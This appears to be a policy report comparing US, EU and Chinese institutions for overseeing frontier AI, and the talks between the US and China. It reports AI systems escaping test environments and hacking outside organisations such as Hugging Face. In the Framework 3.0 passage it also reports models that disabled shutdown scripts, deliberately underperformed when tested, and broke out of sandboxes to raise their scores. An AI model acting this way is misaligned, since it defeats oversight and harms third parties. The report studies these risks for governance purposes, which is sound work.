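The force joins a crowded field. Asia Society describes the main contenders, and the June dispute showed how several of them behave under pressure.

| Body | Claim to lead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House; had a major role in drafting the June order | Frontier models pose dangers beyond hacking; it has less influence than Treasury |
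| NSA | Has secret knowledge of hacking; sets the threshold for review | Its job includes attacking networks as well as defending them; awkward in early talks with China |
| Commerce | Has both the testing centre and the export-control office | The testers have no power over releases; the department also promotes American industry |
| Treasury | Bessent is close to Trump, deals with banks and leads the trade talks with China | Small staff and little history in AI |
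| State | Responsible for arms control and the risk of escalation | Arms control may not suit commercial products |
| White House science office | Advises the president; helped to write the AI Action Plan | Has worked mainly on promoting AI |

According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Both men's offices took part in the technical talks with Anthropic, alongside Commerce, the NSA and the science office. Axios' account of those talks does not mention the State Department, though allied governments were among those affected.

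Official mandates were a poor guide to who had influence. Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, yet Jassy's warning reached him first. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour in the White House, but signing the letter restored his standing there. Cabinet members may therefore have a personal interest in dramatic action, whatever the evidence. Meanwhile, Sacks had left his White House post, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave theirs.

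### A lead agency, a coordinator or a committee

Suppose the NSA wants to delay a model's release for six weeks because the model can break into well-defended networks. Commerce wants the developer to release it next week, and Treasury wants banks to have it immediately so they can repair their systems.

With a lead agency, one official would decide after hearing from the others. If Congress gave this power to the commerce secretary, the testers and the person who can stop a release would be in the same department. Developers would know whom to persuade, and judges would know whose reasons to examine. But the agency's other duties could influence its decisions. Commerce might be too lenient with industry, and the NSA might want to keep a useful flaw secret.

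A lead agency with powers set by statute would also be the most likely of the three to survive a change of president. Asia Society points to nuclear energy, where the United States eventually built permanent institutions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new president could still appoint a different head and change the agency's priorities, much as Trump did with the testing centre, but could not abolish the agency without Congress.

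A White House coordinator would try to get the three departments to agree and, if that failed, take the dispute to the president. This could take a day. Asia Society favors a new AI lead who could draw on every agency's expertise and act as a contact for companies and foreign governments. But a cabinet secretary who sees the president more often could bypass the coordinator.

Such posts also disappear easily. Sacks stepped down when he reached the 130-day limit for temporary government employees, and the State Department's technology envoy, who helped to lead the 2024 talks with China, did not outlast the Biden administration. The next president could also end the Super Intelligence Force. Protecting a coordinator's office by law doesn't guarantee its influence. Congress created the National Cyber Director's post in 2021 and it survived the change of president, yet in June Cairncross was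 still competing with Bessent for control.

An interagency committee would make the departments hear one another's evidence before anyone acted. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which Treasury chairs, is a useful example. It reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, and if its members can't resolve a case, the president can decide whether to block the deal. Congress put the committee into law in 2007, and it has since worked under presidents of both parties. But its reviews can take months, which would be far too slow for AI models. A committee for frontier models would need a deadline of days and a rule for resolving disagreements among its members. The approval process for Fable 5 had some of a committee's drawbacks because several agencies had to agree, and it had no public deadline.

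The best arrangement would probably combine a lead agency with a committee. Commerce could have legal power to pause a release for, say, a week. The committee would have to approve any longer delay and give the developer its reasons. Under this arrangement, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but to extend the pause beyond 19 June he would have had to convince the other agencies that it was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. Anthropic could then have challenged the committee's decision in court.

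## The European AI Office and legal power over models

The European Union's AI Office both employs AI specialists and has legal power over the models they examine. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that they apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The office can therefore enforce the rules against both OpenAI and China's DeepSeek.

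### What developers must do

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, have further obligations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. Under the American order of June 2026, developers choose whether to make that first contact.

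The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties for these models. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its safeguards, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough. A voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral have signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, but signatories aren't legally presumed to have obeyed the Act. Meta has the same duties as the others and must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

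### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, and it had held them for a year before it could compel anyone. If talks fail, it has these powers:

| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The request must relate to the developer's duties or to systemic risk |
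| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with outside experts if needed | The documents were insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult a board of member states |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate; new safeguards require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
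| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" a recall. The wording is mild, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission can fine a company just for ignoring such a request. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

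The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It left the powers over models and the maximum fines unchanged. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The amendments also put the Office in charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. These powers apply to the product rather than the model, though investigators of a chatbot will usually need to examine both.

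*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, demand its weights, its source code and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off its logging so that it can't learn the test questions by watching the testers. British testers, by contrast, need the companies' consent for access.

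The same regulation lets the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. Fines take longer because the Commission has to send the developer its findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. These rules give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in the Fable 5 dispute.

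### The staff and the outside experts

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission proposed another 38 jobs for enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the additional staff as a team already being rolled out, but Soares reports that the jobs depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

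The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on testing and evaluation. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can send the Office a formal alert. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

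For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly or recruit other experts through an open call. It has to consider whether these experts had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may shrink an already small pool of experts.

### The Hugging Face incident under the Act

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that both companies had informed EU officials.

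The Act requires the developer to report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In the Hugging Face case, the developer is OpenAI. Article 55 requires the report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Signatories of the code of practice promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would probably have five days for a break-in like this one. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring may report long after the incident.

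Whether the Act covers such an incident is disputed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore argue the Office has no power over testing. If they are right, a developer would have no duty under these rules to report an unreleased model that escaped from its laboratory and disabled a hospital's network.

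The text also supports the opposing view. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The exemption does not clearly cover new tests on a model that a company already sells. The case for the exemption is strongest for models that have never been released, and outsiders know least about the dangers of those models.

If the Act does apply, the Office could ask OpenAI for records of the escape and of the safeguards that failed. If these were insufficient, it could test the models itself, using the company's computers if necessary. If the results were worrying, it could demand stronger containment or closer monitoring. OpenAI could also offer these measures, and the Commission could make the offer binding and close the case. Taking the models off the European market would punish OpenAI without making its laboratory more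 secure.

By December the Office was still at the first of these steps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some of the questions concerned copyright.

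Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

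On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But as far as is publicly known, by early December it had not ordered an evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules. The Commission is collecting far more evidence than the US Commerce Department made public when it stopped Fable 5, but three months is a long time to spend asking questions if an AI agent is likely to escape again.

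### Expertise, European business and American pressure

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office worked on enforcement. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the 38 proposed recruits all joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people.

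Touzet proposes concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since closely examining four or five developers would cover most of the danger. The July amendments also say that the Office must have "adequate resources", but leave the amount to the ordinary EU budget.

The Office's legal power over models is broader than its ability to assess them, at least for now, and hiring more staff would only partly fix this. Full access to a model is of limited use without difficult tests to run on it, and Britain's institute has spent three years building its own. The Act also covers nuclear, biological and chemical risks, but national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons was correct, the Office would probably have to ask France, the only member with such weapons.

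Businesses complain that the rules hold Europe back. In July 2025, nearly 50 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, urged the EU to pause its AI rules for two years, Dawn (2025) reported. They got part of what they wanted when the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The duties on systemic-risk models affect few European firms directly, because most of the developers are American or Chinese. An aircraft maker that only uses a frontier model does not have to test it for dangerous abilities.

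The maximum fine is harder to defend. The limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a small developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined 75% of it, while the largest companies risk 3%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is unlikely, but a European start-up has more reason to fear the rule than Google does. European companies could also suffer if American developers released their best models elsewhere first to avoid scrutiny.

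American pressure may be the greatest obstacle to using these powers. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so if it restricted an OpenAI model, it would have to deal with any American tariffs that followed. Specialists in the AI Office may find a model dangerous and still fail to persuade colleagues who are trying to protect European exports.

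The Google fine is also evidence against this objection, because the Commission announced it despite months of American criticism. Before August, civil-society groups and researchers urged the Commission to use its new powers with similar resolve, arguing that the credibility of the rules depends on penalties. But Google's services stayed online after the fine, while withdrawing a leading American model would hurt the European businesses, hospitals and software companies that rely on it. Europe has few equally good replacements, so a threat of recall is least believable against the companies whose models most need watching.

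Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which a recall cannot retrieve. Developers that earn little in Europe also have less to lose by ignoring a request.

The power to evaluate a model is easier to use under political pressure than the power to fine or recall, because an evaluation takes no money from the company and leaves the model available to customers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* shows why the Commission might need this power. OpenAI offered access voluntarily before August, while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect. A compulsory test of an American model would show whether the Office can use its legal rights over Washington's objections, and whether its staff can learn anything the developer had not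 already told them.

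## China's regulators and safety institutes

China has required developers to clear AI services with the government since 2023, three years before the EU could enforce its rules on models. The system is run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people post online. Asia Society describes the system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It gives the CAC a power over launches that the American and British testing institutes lack, but the CAC mostly uses that power to control what chatbots tell people.

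### How a chatbot gets cleared

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials interpret this category broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

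The developer carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside firm. The assessment follows requirements that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 and the government reissued as a national standard the next year. The developer then sends the assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the CAC's provincial office. That office checks the documents, tries out the service and forwards the application to the national CAC for a decision. By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

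The 2024 requirements set these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

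The last check stops a developer from passing with a model that simply refuses to discuss Chinese history or politics.

The questions cover 31 risks. The first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others concern discrimination, business misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 document also urges developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these.

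A 90% pass mark is reasonable for testing content but poorly suited to testing for weapons risks, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Clumsy remarks about history would do little harm, but 100 usable answers about nerve agents would be catastrophic. The filing tests are also run with a service's filters on, whereas the American and British institutes often test models without them.

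The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. An unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory would therefore fall outside the filing system. Lawyers argue that it would also fall outside the EU's AI Act. Officials have strong powers over the services that the Measures do cover. They can inspect a service, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service.

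The CAC can also extend its rules fairly quickly. Its regulation on AI companions took about seven months to go from draft to taking effect, though the agency already knew what it wanted on that subject. It published the draft in December 2025, issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026, and put it into force on 15 July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

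### The ministries and the party commissions above them

At least eight other parts of the Chinese state have a claim on frontier AI. Asia Society describes their roles roughly as follows:

| Body | Part in AI policy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Also promotes the industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Investment, data centres and a growing share of AI policy | Not mainly a technical agency |
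| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding; has represented China at safety meetings | Works on innovation more than on control |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Speaks for China in international talks | Lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the others |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence threats | Much of its work is out of sight |
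| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the security of company networks | Overlaps with the CAC |
| The armed forces | Military uses of AI | Report through a separate chain |

The security ministries have become more outspoken about AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security, and that the authorities regard closed American models such as Mythos as a threat to China.

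Ministries of similar rank can't give each other orders, so their disputes go up to Communist Party commissions. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission sits above the CAC. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, is a member, so Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to reach top leaders quickly. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, directs the commission's office and is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps to explain the CAC's emphasis on content. The Central Science and Technology Commission belongs to the development side. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang helps to coordinate the big state AI programmes through it.

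Suppose the CAC wants to hold back a new Alibaba model because it can break into banks' computer systems. The industry ministry wants Chinese firms to have the model at once, and the Ministry of State Security wants time to study it. These bodies answer to different senior officials, and Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately balanced authority over AI among several leaders instead of placing it in one chain of command. Xi or the few men around him would probably have to settle the dispute. They could do so quickly if they took an interest, but otherwise the model might go on sale before the ministries agreed.

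### Framework 2.0 and its successor

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. TC260 published the first version in 2024, and version 2.0 in September 2025 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

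Version 2.0 warns that the very broad data used to train models includes basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It says a model that can also search for documents may help extremists combine this knowledge and get round existing controls. The 2024 version had already told developers to filter sensitive weapons material out of their training data. Filtering, like the American nuclear classifier, would be harder to apply to biology.

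The passage on loss of control goes further than most government documents. It describes an AI system that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then gathers resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power. The passage gives no way to measure any of this, so a tester could not use it to tell whether a particular model was approaching that point.

Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, based on where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how many people use it. The same model would get a higher grade for running a power station than for recommending films. This approach suits ordinary regulation, but it could underrate a model that is dangerous even with few users. A hacking model with 200 users would score low on number of users, but one of them may be able to shut down a hospital with it. The American order of June 2026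 avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on hacking ability.

TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among its drafters, along with research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three grounds for grading but is far more concrete about misbehaving models. It describes cases of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. It also warns of AI that improves itself faster than people can predict, and calls for work on common rules for catastrophic risks.

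The British institute studies the same dangers, so Chinese and Western testers would have little trouble agreeing on a list of topics. Some of the framework's political positions would be harder to agree on. The framework treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software, and it makes promoting innovation the first priority.

The framework isn't law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. It could still have considerable influence, since Chinese companies have good reason to do what the CAC recommends. But no developer has to show that its model passed a test for loss of control.

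### CnAISDA, a network in place of an agency

In February 2025, on the fringes of an AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's version of an AI safety institute. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad and to advise the government at home. It does not test models. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

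The association connects existing institutions, as the Canadian, French and Indian institutes do. This meant the government did not have to choose among rival organisations and could decide later whether to give any of them power over developers. The arrangement also suited the founders, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. They already had good connections in Beijing, and the association gave them a common platform without a fight over budgets. The founders told foreigners that the government supports the association. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

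Asia Society lists six members. Three of them have done substantial work on evaluations:

| Member | What it is | Does it evaluate models? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Yes |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute on a US trade blacklist since 2025 | Yes |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under the industry ministry | Yes |
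| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua | Mainly policy work |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute linked to Andrew Yao | Mainly research |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Think tank under the industry ministry | Mainly support for industry |

Their tests check for problems ranging from content that harms China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. For example, CAICT's safety benchmark has included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, found that an update in May 2025 reported only how often models make things up. All fifteen models tested did so more than 10% of the time. These results are useful to consumers but wouldn't help a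 negotiator who wants to know about hacking.

Asia Society adds that the Chinese institutes do not seem to work as closely with developers as the American centre does, and do not seem to have arrangements with the security ministries for testing models in secret. A Chinese tester may therefore know the methods well but never see a leading model before its release or with its safeguards off.

CnAISDA's international role is also uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would in effect replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. In July 2026, 29 countries joined that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as founding members, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. But the new organisation aims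 to spread AI to developing countries, which requires quite different staff from a testing exchange with Washington. An American delegation would need to meet both the foreign ministry, which can speak with authority, and CnAISDA's members, who can answer technical questions.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The most developed Chinese thresholds for dangerous abilities come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with ordinary monitoring. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its release or even its development.

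To place a model in a zone, the assessor looks at the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and the abilities that would make the harm possible. A model that can write a working attack on a power grid might stay in the yellow zone if only a few vetted engineers can use it, but be in the red zone if anyone can. Unlike version 2.0 of the government framework, this method ties a level of danger to a decision about the model.

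The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and published the results in the same month. No model crossed a red line:

| Area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All green |
| AI research without human control | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
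| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out yellow for most models |

The seventh area, collusion between AI agents, was at an early stage.

These results were reasonable for mid-2025 but are now badly out of date. No model then could have taken over the network in Britain's Zero Energy test. Concordia AI has since run its own monitoring platform. In May 2026, the headlines of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, they reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

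Neither organisation can do anything about such a finding except publish it. The laboratory also develops models, so it sometimes has to evaluate its own, and it has no power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek respect a red line. It would still be a natural counterpart for the American testing centre, which also has technical staff, uses similar methods and lacks authority.

### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

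In 2026 the commerce ministry began seeking some authority over frontier models. It had been holding closed-door talks since June with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and the planning agency was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would put 23 AI technologies under export control.

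China's export catalogue has a list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of technologies whose export is restricted (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025, translated). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the draft could also restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

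A parameter count is easy to check, since anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, but it is a worse guide to ability than the amount of computing used in training. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs nearly twice as much computing as one with 2 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion, if both use all their parameters for every token. The first would probably be more capable, but only the second crosses the threshold. The clause on capabilities could cover the first model, but someone would have to measure those capabilities, which might give one of the testing institutes its first formal role in a decision about a model.

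The Chinese draft is almost the opposite of the American order against Fable 5. Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's servers. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Under these rules, a foreign company might need a Chinese licence to run a restricted model in its own data centre, but a foreign hacker could still send prompts to the model.

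This makes the proposal look more like protection of Chinese technology than a safety measure. The commerce ministry did cite a danger that safety specialists would recognise, systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. But if that were the main worry, exempting online access would make little sense, unless Beijing expects the companies' filters to stop misuse. A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers want foreign customers and the ministry doesn't want foreigners to have the weights.

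The controls could also make verification harder. The US centre tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, but if future Chinese models stay on Chinese servers, American testers will have to use versions with filters on and let the developer see their questions. Concordia AI wrote in October that the controls were not the end of open-weight models, and the promised licences for open-source exports support that. Public comments on the draft were due by 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers the day the draft came out.

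### Whether Beijing could act faster than Washington

Asia Society seems right that China has no evaluator of frontier risk with regulatory power. The CAC regulates public services but tests them mainly for content. The Shanghai laboratory, which tests for dangerous abilities, has no such power.

Beijing might still stop a dangerous model sooner than Washington would. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing app, four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi did not fight the order in court. Chinese AI companies probably wouldn't sue either, and a phone call from a senior official might be enough to make them comply. The CAC also has a published rule that lets it suspend a service, whereas Lutnick had to stretch export law to cover Fable 5.

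But Lutnick acted about a day after Amazon's warning, so speed is not the main difference between the two governments. It is harder to find out that a model is dangerous, and a government that can act in an afternoon gains little if it learns of the danger from a foreign report a week after the release. Officials could see from public documents that Didi had listed abroad, but a model has to be tested. When the British and American institutes found in July that Kimi K3 could take over a small, badly defended network, no Chinese regulator was publicly known to have examined that ability before launch.

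Some Chinese experts also seem to think the existing powers are too narrow. According to AI Safety in China, a senior legal scholar argued in late 2025 that the central government should have authority to pause the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk. His proposal suggests that the law does not already clearly provide this authority. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI but puts no new duties on developers, and groups of scholars are still circulating rival drafts of a general AI law.

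The changes since July 2026 have not created the missing evaluator. The Shanghai organisation is a diplomatic body, Framework 3.0 is advisory, and the export controls would apply only when technology leaves China. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability, described in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). It makes a provider of AI software liable for harm only if the provider was at fault, and the provider's duty of care grows as its systems become more autonomous. This gives developers a reason to test their systems, but courts act only after harm has occurred.

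China's leaders may not have decided how tightly to control AI. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought AI safety had risen much higher on their agenda but that they had not made up their minds about it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that China's free open-weight models win goodwill and cloud customers abroad and put pressure on expensive American rivals. A compulsory test for hacking ability would delay the release of these models, and some would fail it.

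If Beijing wanted an evaluator, it could probably create one faster than Washington, because it already has compulsory filing and several competent institutes. The CAC could add a test of hacking and weapons knowledge to the filing and make one or two CnAISDA members run it on a version of each model without filters. Asia Society expects the talks with the United States may push China to concentrate its testing in a few members. That would cover models offered to the Chinese public. The government would also have to widen the scope of the 2023 Measures to cover models that companies keep to themselves or publish only as weights.

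## The US–China talks from Geneva in 2024 to the dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have twice set up official talks on the risks of AI. Diplomats and White House staff ran the first channel, which met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then lapsed. Trade negotiators opened the second in New York in September 2026.

### One day in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in California in November 2023, and their officials took six months to arrange them. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator.

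The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. They also complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. The Chinese protested against American restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Each government published its own account afterwards, and neither announced a result or a date for another meeting.

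That August, Biden's national security adviser and China's foreign minister discussed a second round, but it never took place, and neither government has fully explained why. Asia Society and Singer disagree about which delegation lacked technical experts, but both governments were probably short of them. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with developers three months after Geneva, and China's association of safety institutes did not exist until February 2025. The two sides would therefore have had few test results to compare, even at a friendly second meeting. The dispute over chips gave Beijing little reason to hurry, and in January 2025 a new administration replaced the Americans who had run the first meeting.

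### Nuclear weapons and the Lima statement

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI before Biden left office. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement on human control of nuclear weapons needed almost no new institutions. Each president already headed his country's nuclear chain of command, so neither had to persuade a company or pass a law. Neither had much reason to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon. The statement required no tests or thresholds, and it gave neither government a way to check the other's compliance.

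It also left "control" undefined. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data and recommends a launch, and an officer has three minutes to approve it. The officer formally makes the decision, but may do little more than trust the recommendation. To rule this out, the two militaries would have to agree on how AI may be used in early warning and tell each other something about how their systems work. They would need specialists in nuclear command as well as AI, and far more openness than either has shown.

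A similar statement about frontier models would be harder to carry out because private companies build them. A president who promises that no dangerous model will be released has to find out what those companies are making.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to create a trade council to negotiate tariff cuts. They also adopted the goal of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", and both governments' negotiators have had to work within that framing since. The AI talks then grew out of the trade talks.

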